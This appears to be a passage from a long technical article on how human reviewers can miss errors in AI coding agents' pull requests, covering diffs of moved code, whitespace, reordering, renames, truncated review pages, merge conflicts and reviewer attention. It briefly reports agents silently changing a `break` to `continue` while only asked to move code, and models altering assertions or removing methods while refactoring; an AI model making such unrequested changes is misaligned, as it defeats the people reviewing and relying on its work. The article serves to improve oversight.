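The opposite mistake is worse for a reviewer. Suppose the moved code contains two long error messages and the model writes the first one in both places. Git colours the second copy as moved because it matches a deleted line and is long enough. In `zebra` mode, it would have a different shade from the lines around it, and the missing message would stay red in the old file. In `blocks` mode, the new file would look as if the model had copied the code perfectly.

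Git's colouring of moved lines appears only in the output of Git's own command. Review websites draw their own diffs, so turning the option on locally doesn't change what they show. Review Board, an open-source review site, labels moved lines with the line numbers they came from or went to, but GitHub's pull request pages have long shown a moved line as an ordinary deletion and addition. A reviewer who wants the colours can download the branch and run the comparison in a terminal, but will do so only if they suspect a problem or have made it a habit.

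### Should tests have caught it?

A reader commenting on the Schneier on Security post was surprised that the team had relied on people reading the code to confirm that a refactoring was correct. The reader argued that automated tests covering both the old and new versions would be more reliable, and that people could then concentrate on the few dozen changed lines the tests had missed.

This is right in principle, because a refactoring should leave behaviour unchanged and a test can check behaviour directly. Another reader, David Leppik, replied that an agent had probably written or updated tests, but perhaps not for every error. Tests of error handling are often more convoluted than the code they check, so programmers may reasonably decide they aren't worth writing. Leppik added that both people and models write tests with subtle bugs that defeat their purpose.

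A test of the museum's function reaches the altered line only if it simulates a failed connection. A simple test makes the first request fail, lets the later ones succeed, and checks that the function logged the failure. The faulty version passes this test, and it returns more bookings than the correct version because it tries again and succeeds. A test can expose the loop by keeping the connection down and setting a time limit, which a programmer would do after thinking of this particular failure. Checking for the exact list of bookings after a failure would also work, if someone had decided what that list should be.

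A third commenter, Clive Robinson, objected more generally that tests need a full specification and that a team separate from the developers should write them. If the same model writes both the code and the tests, it may misread the comment the same way twice. For a refactoring, keeping the tests that existed before the agent started partly avoids this problem. Those tests will catch errors in whatever they already covered, which at Sketch evidently did not include this loop.

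### Was it a failure of accountability?

Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, argues in *Let AI Dangle* that the fault lay with people. Humans reviewed, merged and deployed the code, and each of them could have taken responsibility for catching the error. Ottenheimer wants a named person to vouch for every AI-generated change, and critical code to get real verification beyond approving a diff. Changes to control flow and error handling would get closer review than formatting or renaming.

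Ottenheimer also objects to the clipboard, comparing it to lowering every speed limit to 5 miles an hour after a car accident. On this view, forcing a model to copy byte for byte gives up the abilities that make it useful in order to fix a failure of human process.

The argument about responsibility is persuasive. Somebody has to answer for a change, and a team that blames its tools may not look hard at how it reviews. But Sketch did have a human reviewer, who was working from perhaps 120 lines of red and green. Naming the reviewer in advance might have made that person read more slowly, but the altered line would still have looked like the others.

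The proposal for closer review of control flow has the same problem. The Sketch change altered control flow inside error handling, so it belonged in the stricter category. But the agent appeared to be only moving code, and a team that sorted changes by their description would have given it the lighter review. Someone would have had to find the changed word before they could sort the change correctly.

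The speed-limit comparison seems mistaken. An agent that pastes a block exactly can still edit it afterwards, as a person can, in a separate step that someone can see. Exact pasting prevents only accidental changes. flyingpenguin calls the switch from `break` to `continue` a reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous intent. That might be fair if someone had asked the agent to improve the error handling, but someone who asks for code to be moved wants the same code in a different place.

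Leppik thought both sides had a fair point but neither remedy would be enough. Bruce Schneier, the security writer who runs the blog, similarly thought that specific patches can prevent this exact failure, but that the larger problem of software altering what it was meant to preserve is much harder to solve. A clipboard doesn't help when an agent has good reason to rewrite a block while moving it, and someone still has to compare the two versions.

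## When do whitespace, reordering and renaming change what a program does?

An error in a moved block is hard to find because the diff marks so many correct lines the same way. Whitespace changes, reordering and renaming can be even harder to review, because every marked line may be correct or the line that matters may not be marked. Reviewers often skim these edits as tidying, which is usually harmless.

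### A line that drops out of its loop

Suppose the museum's program saves new bookings like this:

```
def save_all(bookings):
    for booking in bookings:
        check(booking)
        save(booking)
```

Python uses indentation to decide which lines belong to a loop. If an agent removes four spaces in front of the last line, Git displays this:

```
 def save_all(bookings):
     for booking in bookings:
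         check(booking)
-        save(booking)
+    save(booking)
```

With three bookings, the old version saves all three. The new version checks all three but saves only the last, because the save now runs once, after the loop. A test with a single booking passes with both versions.

A reviewer who knows Python would probably notice this if the diff showed it. But Git's `-w` option ignores whitespace when it compares lines, and the two files differ only in their spaces, so the diff is empty with that option on.

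In Java or JavaScript, braces mark where a loop begins and ends, so changing a line's indentation would only make the code look untidy. Most whitespace changes in those languages are harmless, except inside quoted text. In YAML, a common format for settings files, indentation determines which settings belong together. Makefiles, which hold build commands, normally need a tab rather than spaces before each command.

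### What the ignore-whitespace options leave out

Git's manual lists several options for ignoring whitespace. Each can hide a change that matters.

| Option | What Git ignores | A change it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| `--ignore-cr-at-eol` | A carriage return at the end of a line, an extra character that Windows files traditionally have | A script gains Windows line endings and no longer starts on Linux |
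| `--ignore-space-at-eol` | Any whitespace at the end of a line | A Markdown document loses the two trailing spaces that force a line break |
| `-b` | Whitespace at the end of a line, and changes in the amount of whitespace elsewhere | `save(booking)` goes from eight leading spaces to four |
| `-w` | All whitespace within lines, even where one version has none | `rm -r tickets/old` becomes `rm -r tickets /old`, which deletes the whole `tickets` folder |
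| `--ignore-blank-lines` | Changes made up only of blank lines | Two paragraphs of an email to visitors run together |

The `-b` option still shows a space that appears where there was none, but it can miss a change in indentation that alters what the program does. It misses the museum's error because the loop is inside a function, where the last line goes from eight leading spaces to four, and `-b` treats those as the same. It would show the error if the loop stood at the top level of the file, where the last line would go from four spaces to none.

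People use these options because the full diff can be nearly unreadable. *Quick Tip* (Vandehey, 2020) describes a change to a web page that added one element around existing content and removed a few others. This added indentation to almost every line, so the diff marked almost every line as changed. With whitespace hidden, the diff showed only the real additions and removals.

The same thing happens in Python when an agent puts 40 existing lines under a new condition, such as `if museum_is_open():`. The full diff has 40 deletions and 41 insertions, and the `-w` diff has one insertion. Hiding whitespace even helps reviewers catch the kind of error that caused the Sketch outage. If the agent retyped the 40 lines and changed a word in one, the `-w` diff would show little besides the new condition and the altered line.

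But the agent might indent only the first 39 lines and leave the last one outside the condition, where it runs even when the museum is closed. Neither diff would mark that line, since it is unchanged. In the full diff, a reader could at least see that it follows 39 lines with deeper indentation.

So a reviewer of Python code needs one view without whitespace changes to check the words, and another with them to check the structure. Review sites make it easy to use only the first. GitHub's *Ignore white space in code review* explains that trivial whitespace changes create noise, and that since 2011 people have been able to hide them by adding `?w=1` to a page's address. GitHub later added a button. GitLab's *Changes in merge requests* gives a similar reason for its own setting. GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests* calls the diff without whitespace changes "a more accurate view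 of the substantial changes". That is true of most web pages but not of the museum's loop.

GitHub also remembers a reviewer's choice to hide whitespace on each pull request, according to its *Hiding whitespace is now remembered for each pull request* (2021). This is convenient, but it could cause trouble when an agent pushes several rounds of fixes. A reviewer might hide whitespace on Monday to get through a large re-indentation, then return on Wednesday to check a small correction with the setting still on. The browser extension in Barré's *Hide whitespaces GitHub* hides whitespace on every pull request.

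Reviewers can't always see whitespace changes, even when a diff includes them. If an agent replaces a Makefile's tab with eight spaces, the deleted and inserted lines can look the same. Version 7.0 of Bitbucket, Atlassian's code-hosting product, dropped an option that displayed tabs and spaces as visible marks. In *Show whitespace characters in pull request diffs*, a request on Atlassian's issue tracker, a user complained that developers now found it very difficult to check Makefiles and Python scripts. Atlassian's *Bring back "show whitespace characters" in Pull Request view* reports that the marks returned in version 7.16.

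A related problem is that some characters display differently from how a compiler reads them, so the program a reviewer sees is not the one the computer runs. Reviewers can't catch this by looking more closely, but GitHub and several code editors now show a warning when a file contains such characters.

### Two correct lines in the wrong order

Suppose a group visit to the museum costs 100. The group has a coupon worth 10, and there is a 20% discount on weekdays. The program takes off the coupon first:

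(100 − 10) × 0.8 = 72

An agent tidying the function swaps the two steps:

100 × 0.8 − 10 = 70

The diff looks like this:

```
 def group_price(price):
-    price = price - 10
     price = price * 0.8
+    price = price - 10
     return price
```

The removed line and the added line are identical, and both are correct. The diff doesn't show which order the museum wants, so a reviewer has to know or look up the pricing policy.

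For a price p, a coupon c and a discount rate r, the old order gives (p − c)(1 − r) and the new order gives p(1 − r) − c. The difference is c × r, which is 2 here at any price. It is zero if either the coupon or the discount is zero. Tests that use the coupon on a weekend or the weekday discount without a coupon will therefore pass, and only a test that combines the two will fail.

Swapping two statements is safe if neither changes anything that the other reads or changes, and if neither can stop the program before the other runs. Saving a file, sending a message and charging a card all count as changes. The two price steps fail this test because both read and change `price`. Some swaps that fail the test are harmless, such as two percentage discounts, which give the same result in either order, apart from rounding. A reviewer can apply the test quickly to a few lines.

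The condition about stopping is easy to forget. Suppose the program reserves a place on a tour and then charges the visitor's card. If the agent reverses the steps, a successful booking ends the same way. But if the tour is full, the program now charges the visitor before the reservation fails.

### Rules, request handlers and start-up code

A settings file that gives each setting a name and a value usually works the same in any order. If the file contains a list of rules, however, reordering them can change what the program does, because a rule's position can decide whether it has any effect.

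Git has a harmless example of such a list, an optional file that sets the order in which a diff shows the changed files. Each line is a pattern, and a file's position depends on the first pattern it matches. If `tests/*` comes before `*.py`, Python tests appear ahead of the other Python files. Swapping the two patterns only mixes the tests in with the other Python files.

The museum's website might use the same principle for access:

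```
-deny   everyone   /reports/payroll
 allow  staff      /reports/*
+deny   everyone   /reports/payroll
```

In the old version, the `deny` rule blocks staff who request the payroll report. In the new version, the `allow` rule matches first, so all staff can read it. The `deny` rule is still in the file, so a hurried reviewer who looks for it will find it. A test that checks whether staff can open other reports still passes.

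Some systems apply the last matching rule instead, as Git does with the file that lists what it should ignore. There, the swap above would protect the payroll report, so a reviewer has to know which matching rule the program applies.

Many web frameworks also choose the code that handles a request by going down a list until a pattern matches. Suppose `/tours/new` opens a form for creating a tour, and `/tours/<name>` shows the tour with a given name. If an agent puts the general pattern first, a request for the form makes the program look for a tour called "new". Someone will probably notice that quickly. Reordering is worse if the list also contains a login check, which in many frameworks protects only the handlers below it. If an agent sorts the list alphabetically and the login check ends up below the handler for private reports, the site will serve those reports to anyone, and staff who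 are already logged in will see no difference.

Start-up code has similar dependencies, which are often not visible in the code. If the program opens the till before it loads the settings, the till may start with a default currency. In Python, importing a file runs any code at its top level, so sorting imports can change the order in which files run their code. Sorting is normally harmless because most imports only define things for later use. Moving function definitions is usually harmless too, unless two functions share a name or something calls one while the file is still loading.

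Git's colouring of moved lines can show that a line's text is intact, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the new order changes what the program does.

### The use that a rename misses

Suppose the museum's program stores what a visitor paid in `ticket.price`, and an agent renames it to `ticket.price_paid` to distinguish it from the listed price. The program uses the name in 15 places, and the agent updates 14 of them. The diff has 14 pairs like this one:

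```
-    total += ticket.price
+    total += ticket.price_paid
```

A reviewer can check all 28 marked lines and find nothing wrong. The missed use is in the refund code:

```
def refund(ticket):
    pay_back(ticket.card)
    ticket.price = 0
```

Nobody edited this function, so it has no marked line, and unless it is close to another change it won't appear at all.

In Java, the compiler would reject the leftover name. Python checks such names only when it runs the line. The refund code assigns a value to `ticket.price`, so Python by default creates a new attribute with that name, whereas reading the missing attribute would raise an error. The refund therefore succeeds but sets a `price` that nothing else uses. The daily total, which now adds up `price_paid`, still includes the refunded ticket.

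A reviewer can look for uses that a rename missed by searching the whole project for the old name. This works well for a name like `late_arrival_surcharge`, but a search for `price` may return several hundred results, most of them unrelated.

Some uses are also hard to find by following the code:

- **Names in strings.** A receipt template may contain `{price}`, and Python can look up an attribute whose name is held in a string. A text search will find these, but it won't find a name that the program puts together from parts, such as `child_` and `price`.
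- **Stored data.** Last year's tickets may be in a file that labels the amount `price`. After the rename, the program looks for `price_paid` and finds nothing. All 15 uses in the code could be correct, and tests that create new tickets would pass.
- **Other programs.** If a ticket agency's website reads `price` from the museum's system, the use that breaks is in code the museum can't search.

A blind find-and-replace can instead change too much. It would update the receipt template, but it might also change the word visitors see on the receipt from "price" to "price_paid".

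Inherited methods can go wrong without any error, even after the agent has updated every call. In this example, a child's ticket is a kind of ticket with its own fee:

```
class Ticket:
    def fee(self):
        return 14

class ChildTicket(Ticket):
    def fee(self):
        return 6
```

Suppose the agent renames `fee` to `entry_fee` in `Ticket` and everywhere the method is called, but not in `ChildTicket`, which is in another file. When the program calls `entry_fee` on a child's ticket, Python finds no such method in `ChildTicket` and uses the one inherited from `Ticket`, so children now pay 14. The same mistake is possible in Java, although the compiler will catch it if the programmer has marked the method in `ChildTicket` as an override.

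### How often models get renames wrong

In *RefactorAssist*, Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026) asked four language models to refactor code from ten open-source Java projects. They started from 10,000 pairs of a method and a test it passed, and discarded any output in which an automatic detector found no refactoring. A refactoring counted as correct if the project still compiled and the associated tests still passed.

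The median failure rate across projects was 19.2% for GPT-4o, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet, 26.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 33.9% for StarCoder2. Neither adding worked examples to the prompt nor refactoring a whole class instead of one method made a significant difference.

One of the researchers then examined 300 failures by hand and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of the failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood the context or invented something, such as an unnecessary method | 24.3% |
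| Renamed something incorrectly or inconsistently | 15.3% |
| Added new functions or variables that changed behaviour | 13.7% |
| Left the code incomplete, for example without a return statement | 11.3% |
| Made syntax or structural errors, such as unmatched brackets | 9.7% |
| Failed to handle unusual inputs | 9.0% |
| Mixed up types of data | 8.7% |
| Used variables where they were not available, or caused conflicts | 8.0% |

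The failures seem to come from StarCoder2, the weakest of the four. If the sample is typical, renaming errors broke about one in twenty of its refactorings.

These figures probably overstate the problem for current agents. All four models are old, and the basic prompt contained only the code to refactor. A model that renames a public method can't update callers in other files if those files aren't in the prompt. An agent can search the project, run the tests and try again. Cordeiro and colleagues tested a setup of that kind, which applied some automatic fixes and then allowed up to ten rounds of repair. The share of StarCoder2's refactorings that passed rose from 68.4% to 93.4%.

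In the repair experiments, StarCoder2 given only the diff repaired 23.6% of the failures that remained after the automatic fixes. It repaired 70.8% when it also received the error log and GPT-4o's explanation of the failure. People may get more out of a diff than a weak model does, but their job is also easier when a failed test shows them where to look.

However, the study could count only errors that stopped the code from compiling or made a test fail. The refund error and the problem with last year's tickets could pass both checks, and the study does not estimate how common such errors are.

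Newer models still make risky changes when they refactor. In *REFINE*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each refactor 450 Java files. The models removed about 70% of the code-quality problems that an automatic checker had flagged. But some of the refactored files also had important assertions altered (checks that stop a program or test when something is wrong) or public methods removed. Removing a method, like renaming it, breaks any code elsewhere that still calls it. The researchers did not run the projects' tests, so they could not say how many of these changes broke anything. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that the refactoring preserved behaviour.

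### When a rename should spread to other names

Programmers often want to rename a concept that occurs in many names. Bellur, Ullah and colleagues call this coordinated renaming in *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (2026). They found that 57% of renames in 609,000 commits from 100 Java projects occurred together with related ones. A typical group had five renames across four files.

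Their main example comes from Apache Flink, a data-processing system, where a developer changed "join hint" to "query hint" in 24 names across 39 files. The developer deliberately kept the old names of some public methods, such as `getAllJoinHints`. When the researchers gave the same task to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it changed 6 of the 24 names and 4 of the 39 files.

Other agents found more of the names that developers had changed, but they also renamed many that the developers had left alone. On a set of recent commits, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini found 73% of the developers' renames, but these made up only 28% of its renames. OpenCode, another coding agent, once ran a script that replaced "doc" with "document" throughout a project, making over 3,700 unnecessary renames.

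These results are limited evidence of broken code, because a program may still run correctly with inconsistent terms if an agent misses a related name. The researchers also scored the agents against what developers had done in a single commit, so a sensible rename that the developers had put off counted as an error. The agents in the larger comparison used small models, which may do worse than the best available.

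Even when unnecessary renames are correct, though, 3,700 of them can hide the agent's other changes from a reviewer.

Bellur and colleagues built a tool that proposes each rename to the developer and, if the developer accepts, carries it out with a code editor's own rename command. On the same commits, with a simulated developer accepting or rejecting each proposal, the tool found 53% of the names, fewer than Codex did, but 45% of its proposals were right. The editor updates every reference it can trace and refuses a rename that would clash with another variable or change which inherited method runs. It would have updated the museum's refund code if it could determine the type of `ticket`, which is easier in Java than in Python, but it couldn't have updated last year's tickets.

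## What does a review page hide or cut short?

In the examples so far, the reviewer had the whole diff on screen. Review websites often load only part of a long file, collapse program-generated files and leave out unchanged code. A reviewer can usually open the hidden text, but first has to notice that it is missing. An approval can also stay in place after the code has changed.

### What loads when the page opens

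Current limits on diff size appear in GitHub's *Repository limits*, GitLab's *Diff limits administration* and, for Bitbucket, Atlassian's *Limits for viewing content and diffs*.

| Site | What it shows at first | Upper limits | What happens above them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Up to 400 lines or 20 KB of each file's diff | 20,000 lines or 500 KB per file; 20,000 lines, 1 MB or 300 files in all | GitHub does not show the excess |
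| GitLab | Files stay collapsed once a diff reaches 10% of any limit | 200 KB, 50,000 lines or 1,000 files | GitLab marks the diff "Too large", and nobody can expand it on the page |
| Bitbucket | Everything within the limits | 2,000 changed lines or 100 KB per file; 8,000 changed lines or 200 files in all | Files load one at a time |

GitLab's figures are the defaults for organisations that run their own copy, and administrators can raise them. According to GitHub's *How we made diff pages three times faster*, such limits exist to reduce the load on file servers and to keep pages from growing too large for a browser to handle well.

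Suppose an agent adds QR codes to the tickets on the museum's website, which is written in JavaScript. It needs one new library, and its pull request changes four files:

| File | Contents | Changed lines | Size of the diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| `booking.js` | The booking code | 900 | 36 KB |
| `package-lock.json` | The exact version of every library the site installs | 1,690 | 80 KB |
| `package.json` | The libraries the site asks for by name | 1 | Under 1 KB |
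| `site.min.js` | A compressed copy of the site's code, which a program builds for browsers | 2 | 60 KB |

On GitHub, the reviewer initially sees the one line in `package.json` and at most 400 lines of `booking.js`. GitHub treats the other two files as generated, so it shows only their names and line counts. The reviewer therefore starts with at most 401 of the 2,593 changed lines, or about 15%. They may see only the `package.json` line, because GitHub often replaces the code of a file over the threshold with a link to load it.

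GitLab would also collapse `booking.js`, because 36 KB is more than 10% of the 200 KB limit. The GitLab page would therefore open with one changed line visible. Bitbucket would show all 2,593 lines unless an administrator had excluded some of the files.

The reviewer can approve the pull request at this point on any of the three sites. A good habit is to compare the number of changed lines with what is on screen, then open `booking.js`, the only long file that the agent wrote itself. GitLab has a "Viewed" box for each file, but a reviewer can tick it without expanding the file. A site could instead track what it has displayed and, before approval, warn the reviewer that 2,192 changed lines were never on their screen.

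Larger changes exceed the upper limits. If an agent moved the whole website to a new framework and changed 350 files, GitHub would leave out at least 50 of them. Review pages usually list files alphabetically, so the missing ones could include much of the `tests` folder. To see them, the reviewer would have to download the branch and run Git's diff command.

### What faster pages give up

Even a diff within the limits can make a browser very slow to respond. GitHub's *The uphill climb of making diff lines performant* describes pages with over 400,000 elements that used more than 1 GB of memory and barely responded to clicks. GitHub made a redesigned page the default in 2026. The company's engineers simplified the code that draws each line, and in a test with 10,000 changed lines, the delay after a click fell from about 450 milliseconds to 100.

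They went further for pull requests with more than 10,000 lines, counting the unchanged lines around the edits. For these, the browser holds only the lines on screen and swaps in others as the reader scrolls, a technique called virtualization. This cut memory use to about a tenth and reduced the delay from 275–700 milliseconds or more to 40–80 milliseconds.

In this mode, the browser no longer has the whole diff. When the mode was still experimental, GitHub (2026) warned that searching the page, selecting all the text, printing and some browser extensions might not work. Search matters most to a reviewer. Someone who looks for `refund` with the browser's search might get no matches in a diff that contains a dozen, and the browser doesn't indicate that it searched only a small part of the diff.

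In February 2026, GitHub restricted virtualization, which keeps only the part of a diff near the visible area in the page, to the largest pull requests. Browser search therefore works in most reviews but can miss text in the largest diffs, which are also the hardest to check by scrolling. Even on smaller pages, it can't find text in files that GitHub hasn't loaded yet. Reviewers can avoid both problems by searching a downloaded copy of the diff, which GitLab offers as a plain text file, though a search box that covered the full diff would be easier.

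### Why sites fold generated files

Folding saves a great deal of scrolling. Atlassian shows a real case in which a one-line change to `package.json` altered 1,690 lines of a lock file, the number used for the museum's lock file. GitLab's *Provide a means to mark files as generated, vendored, docs, etc*, a request on the company's issue tracker, complained that such files fill the page and cause "review-fatigue". GitLab now folds lock files, compressed scripts and several other types by default, on the grounds that they rarely need review. GitLab's *[Feedback] Collapse diffs of generated files in merge requests* adds that folding makes pages load faster.

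A project can change what gets folded through a file called `.gitattributes`. These lines follow the format that GitHub uses:

```
qr_table.js         linguist-generated
package-lock.json   -linguist-generated
```

The first line folds a file that GitHub would otherwise show, and the second makes GitHub show the lock file. GitLab has an equivalent setting, which takes effect once the change reaches the main branch. Bitbucket keeps its list on a settings page that only administrators can edit, according to Atlassian's *Exclude files from pull request diffs*. An excluded file stays in the list of changed files, but a card with a link replaces its diff.

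The case for folding is strong, because hardly anyone would read 1,690 lines of version numbers carefully. But some mistakes show up only in folded files. The agent needed one library, but if it rebuilt the lock file from scratch, it may have upgraded fifty others, any of which could change how the site behaves. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) ignored lock files when it counted the dependencies that agents add, because those files contain many packages that the project doesn't use directly. That makes sense for studying which libraries agents choose, but the museum's site still installs those indirect packages.

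A reviewer can open the lock file and look for version changes unrelated to the task. A review site could make this quicker with a summary, such as "7 libraries added, 50 upgraded".

An agent might fix a bug directly in the compressed script, `site.min.js`, which works until the next build overwrites the fix. It might also correct the source without rebuilding the script. If the build gives the same output every time, an automated check can catch both mistakes by rebuilding the file and comparing the result with the agent's version.

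Folding patterns can also be too broad. One of GitLab's examples folds everything in a `docs` folder, which in many projects includes pages people wrote by hand. So reviewers should read every change to `.gitattributes`, and a project can require approval from a named owner of that file.

### Code that nobody edited

As with the museum's sign for under-16s, an edit can break unchanged code that the diff leaves out. Suppose the museum stores its members' discount as a percentage, and an agent changes it to a fraction:

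```
 def member_discount(member):
-    return 20
+    return 0.2
```

The agent also updates the ticket desk's code, but not this line in the gift shop's:

```
total = price * (100 - member_discount(member)) / 100
```

A member who used to pay 40 for a book priced at 50 now pays 49.90. Most missed renames cause an error, but the shop's code runs without one because the function's name is the same.

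Expanding the diff doesn't help much. On GitLab, each click adds 20 unchanged lines from the same file, but the shop's code is in a file that isn't on the page. GitHub's new page lets reviewers comment on any line of a changed file, but the shop's file is unchanged. The reviewer has to search the repository for `member_discount` and check each caller, which is worth doing whenever a change affects what a function accepts or returns. A review site could list the callers that the pull request leaves untouched, at least in languages where a tool can trace them reliably.

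Reviewers do sometimes mention code outside the diff. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub repositories, using a program to look up the names in each comment. Of these comments, 6.5% mentioned an existing part of the repository outside the change. In one, a reviewer told an agent that a function defined elsewhere was more commonly used for the task.

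The odds of such a comment were 35% higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, with a margin of error from 15% to 59%. People's pull requests in the same repositories showed a similar pattern, so the need for outside context doesn't seem unique to agents. The true share is probably above 6.5%, because the program missed many references. But the study could only count what reviewers wrote, so it would have missed any caller that nobody thought to check.

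### How a resolved conflict looks

When two branches change the same lines in different ways, Git usually reports a conflict, and someone has to write the combined version. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) simulated merges for 107,026 agent-authored pull requests and found conflicts in 27.67%. The study included only pull requests that were still open or had closed without a merge, so the rate across all agent-authored pull requests may well be lower. Larger changes conflicted more often, with a rate of about 10% in the group with a median of 2 changed lines and nearly 30% in the group with a median of 25.

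Agents now resolve merge conflicts too. GitHub's *Fix merge conflicts in three clicks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a button that asks Copilot to resolve the conflicts, check that the tests still pass and push the result. By July, GitHub (2026) had added the button to its phone app.

A wrong resolution can be hard to see. Suppose the museum's main branch raises the full price from 12 to 14, while an agent's branch subtracts a discount from the same price. The combined line should be `price = 14 - discount`. If whoever resolves the conflict keeps the line from the agent's branch, the pull request shows this:

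```
-    price = 14
+    price = 12 - discount
```

Before the conflict, the diff had the same green line, but the red line was `price = 12`. A reviewer who remembers approving the green line may not notice that the merge would now undo the price rise. If the resolution had kept the main branch's `price = 14` instead, the discount would be lost and the diff would show no change there, because the two branches would match.

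Git's usual display of a merge commit doesn't reveal either mistake, since it leaves out places where the result is identical to one side. A newer option, `--remerge-diff`, does. It repeats the merge, leaves the conflict unresolved and compares that text with what the person or agent committed. For the first mistake, the output would look roughly like this:

```
-<<<<<<< agent's branch
     price = 12 - discount
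-=======
-    price = 14
->>>>>>> main branch
```

The reviewer can now see both conflicting versions and which one was kept. *show, log*, the commit message for the change to Git, notes that the option also shows edits made outside the conflict. A review site could show this view whenever a pull request contains a resolved conflict. Haacked (2014), a programmer's blog, observed that developers often treat resolving a conflict as trivial, although a bad resolution can bring back bugs the team thought it had fixed.

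### When code changes after an approval

An agent may push more commits after a reviewer has approved its work, perhaps to resolve a merge conflict or answer another reviewer's comment. The three sites handle the earlier approval differently.

| Site | The approval by default | Settings that require a fresh review |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Stays | Cancel approvals when the diff changes, or require someone other than the person who pushed last to approve that push |
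| GitLab, paid tiers | Cancelled if the diff has changed | On by default; a project can instead cancel only the approvals of people who own the changed files |
| Bitbucket | Stays | Cancel approvals when the branch changes, on the Premium plan only |

GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that GitHub records the diff when a reviewer approves a change. With the first setting, even updating the branch cancels the approval if the update alters that diff. The second setting keeps older approvals but requires one on the latest push. With either setting, GitHub also rejects a manually prepared merge unless it exactly matches the one GitHub would make.

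OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from an open-source security group, recommends cancelling approvals when new code is added, because otherwise buggy code can reach the main branch without review. But GitLab's *Smarter approval resets in merge requests* pointed out that authors had to get new approvals even when an update didn't alter the proposed change. To avoid this, GitLab now compares a fingerprint of the diff before and after the update. Atlassian's *Suggest or require checks before a merge* describes a similar option for Bitbucket.

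Requiring new approval only when the diff changes seems the best arrangement for agents' work. An agent that pushes five rounds of fixes in an afternoon will still need five more approvals, but GitLab can shorten the later rounds by hiding files a reviewer has marked as viewed, until their contents change.

Atlassian's *Improve PR approval functionality on the UI and REST API*, a request about Bitbucket, notes that a reviewer will probably miss a commit that arrives just as they approve. A site could prevent this by attaching each approval to the version on the reviewer's screen and rejecting the approval if a newer version exists.

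Even a fresh approval doesn't cover mistakes in the merge itself. Busy projects often use a merge queue, which tests approved pull requests together before merging them. On April 23, 2026, a fault in GitHub's queue made some merges undo changes from earlier ones. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories. The fault occurred only when the queue handled several pull requests as a group and squashed each one into a single commit. Reviewers could not have caught it, because their pages showed the correct diffs and the fault came later. A platform could catch such faults by comparing each merge's changes to the main branch with the approved diff.

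## Where does a reviewer's attention go?

Reviewers don't read every changed line with equal care, even when the review page shows them all. In experiments, they missed one kind of mistake more often when its file came last, and they did better on small changes than on large ones. Most of this evidence comes from code that people wrote, but it probably applies to agents' changes too, since the same people read them on the same pages.

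### Files at the end of the list

GitHub and most other review sites list changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied whether a file's place in that list affects how well people review it. They began with 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Only 26,685 of these, about one in eight, had any review comments from people. In pull requests with two to ten files, the first files got the most comments, and later files tended to get fewer. The link was weak, with a correlation of about −0.2 (0 means no link and −1 a perfect one). But it remained after they accounted for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test.

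Comments are only a rough measure of attention, because a reviewer may read a file closely and have nothing to say about it. So the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people, 72 of them software developers, to review a change made up of five short Java files. Two of the files contained a planted mistake, which the researchers didn't mention. One of these files came first and the other last, in an order chosen at random for each participant. The researchers renamed the files so that the list was alphabetical either way.

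One mistake was in a discount rule. A comment above the code said that customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code checked for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got nothing. The other mistake was in a calculation of shipping costs, where the code for each country should end with `break`. That line was missing for the UK, so the program continued into the next case and doubled the cost.

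| Mistake | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 people (61%) | 18 of 50 people (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 people (52%) | 24 of 56 people (43%) |

If position made no difference, a gap as large as the one for the discount rule would appear in only about one experiment in 90. The gap for the missing `break` could easily be due to chance.

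Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the discount mistake were 64% lower when the file came last. The odds are the chance of finding the mistake divided by the chance of missing it. With the file first, 34 people found it and 22 didn't, so the odds were 34/22, or 1.55. With the file last, 18 found it and 32 didn't, so the odds were 18/32, or 0.56, which is 64% lower. The chance of finding the mistake falls by a different percentage. For example, a 50% chance means odds of 1. Lowering those odds by 64% gives 0.36, which is a chance of 0.36/1.36, or about 26%.

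*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) misquotes this result twice, stating that reviewers were 64% more likely to detect bugs in the first file than in the last. The correct figure for the discount mistake is 69%, so the misquoted number is close by coincidence. A larger problem is that the paper applies the figure to bugs in general, when the experiment found a clear effect for only one of the two bugs tested.

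Fregnan and colleagues suggest that finding the two mistakes took different amounts of thought. To find the discount mistake, a reviewer has to read the comment, work out what the code does and notice that the two don't match. A missing `break` is a familiar pattern, and one participant who found it described looking for it out of habit. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment was too small to confirm it, because the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

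On average, the first file was on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet 73% of participants said afterwards that a file's position had not affected whether they found the discount mistake. Reviewers can't easily correct for an effect they don't notice. The researchers expected position to matter more in longer changes, but they limited the change to five files so that fewer people would give up partway.

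### Do later bug fixes show what reviewers missed?

Rahman, Codabux and Roy looked for an effect of file position in a much larger dataset of 330,343 merged pull requests, each with at least two files, from 182 projects. For each file that changed again in a later pull request, they checked whether the next change was a bug fix, judging by words such as "fix", "error" and "crash" in the commit messages. If it was, they took it as a sign that the earlier review had probably missed a defect. The next change was a bug fix for 56.7% of these files at position 1 and 61.5% at position 30. The correlation between a file's position and a later bug fix was about 0.02, which is close to zero.

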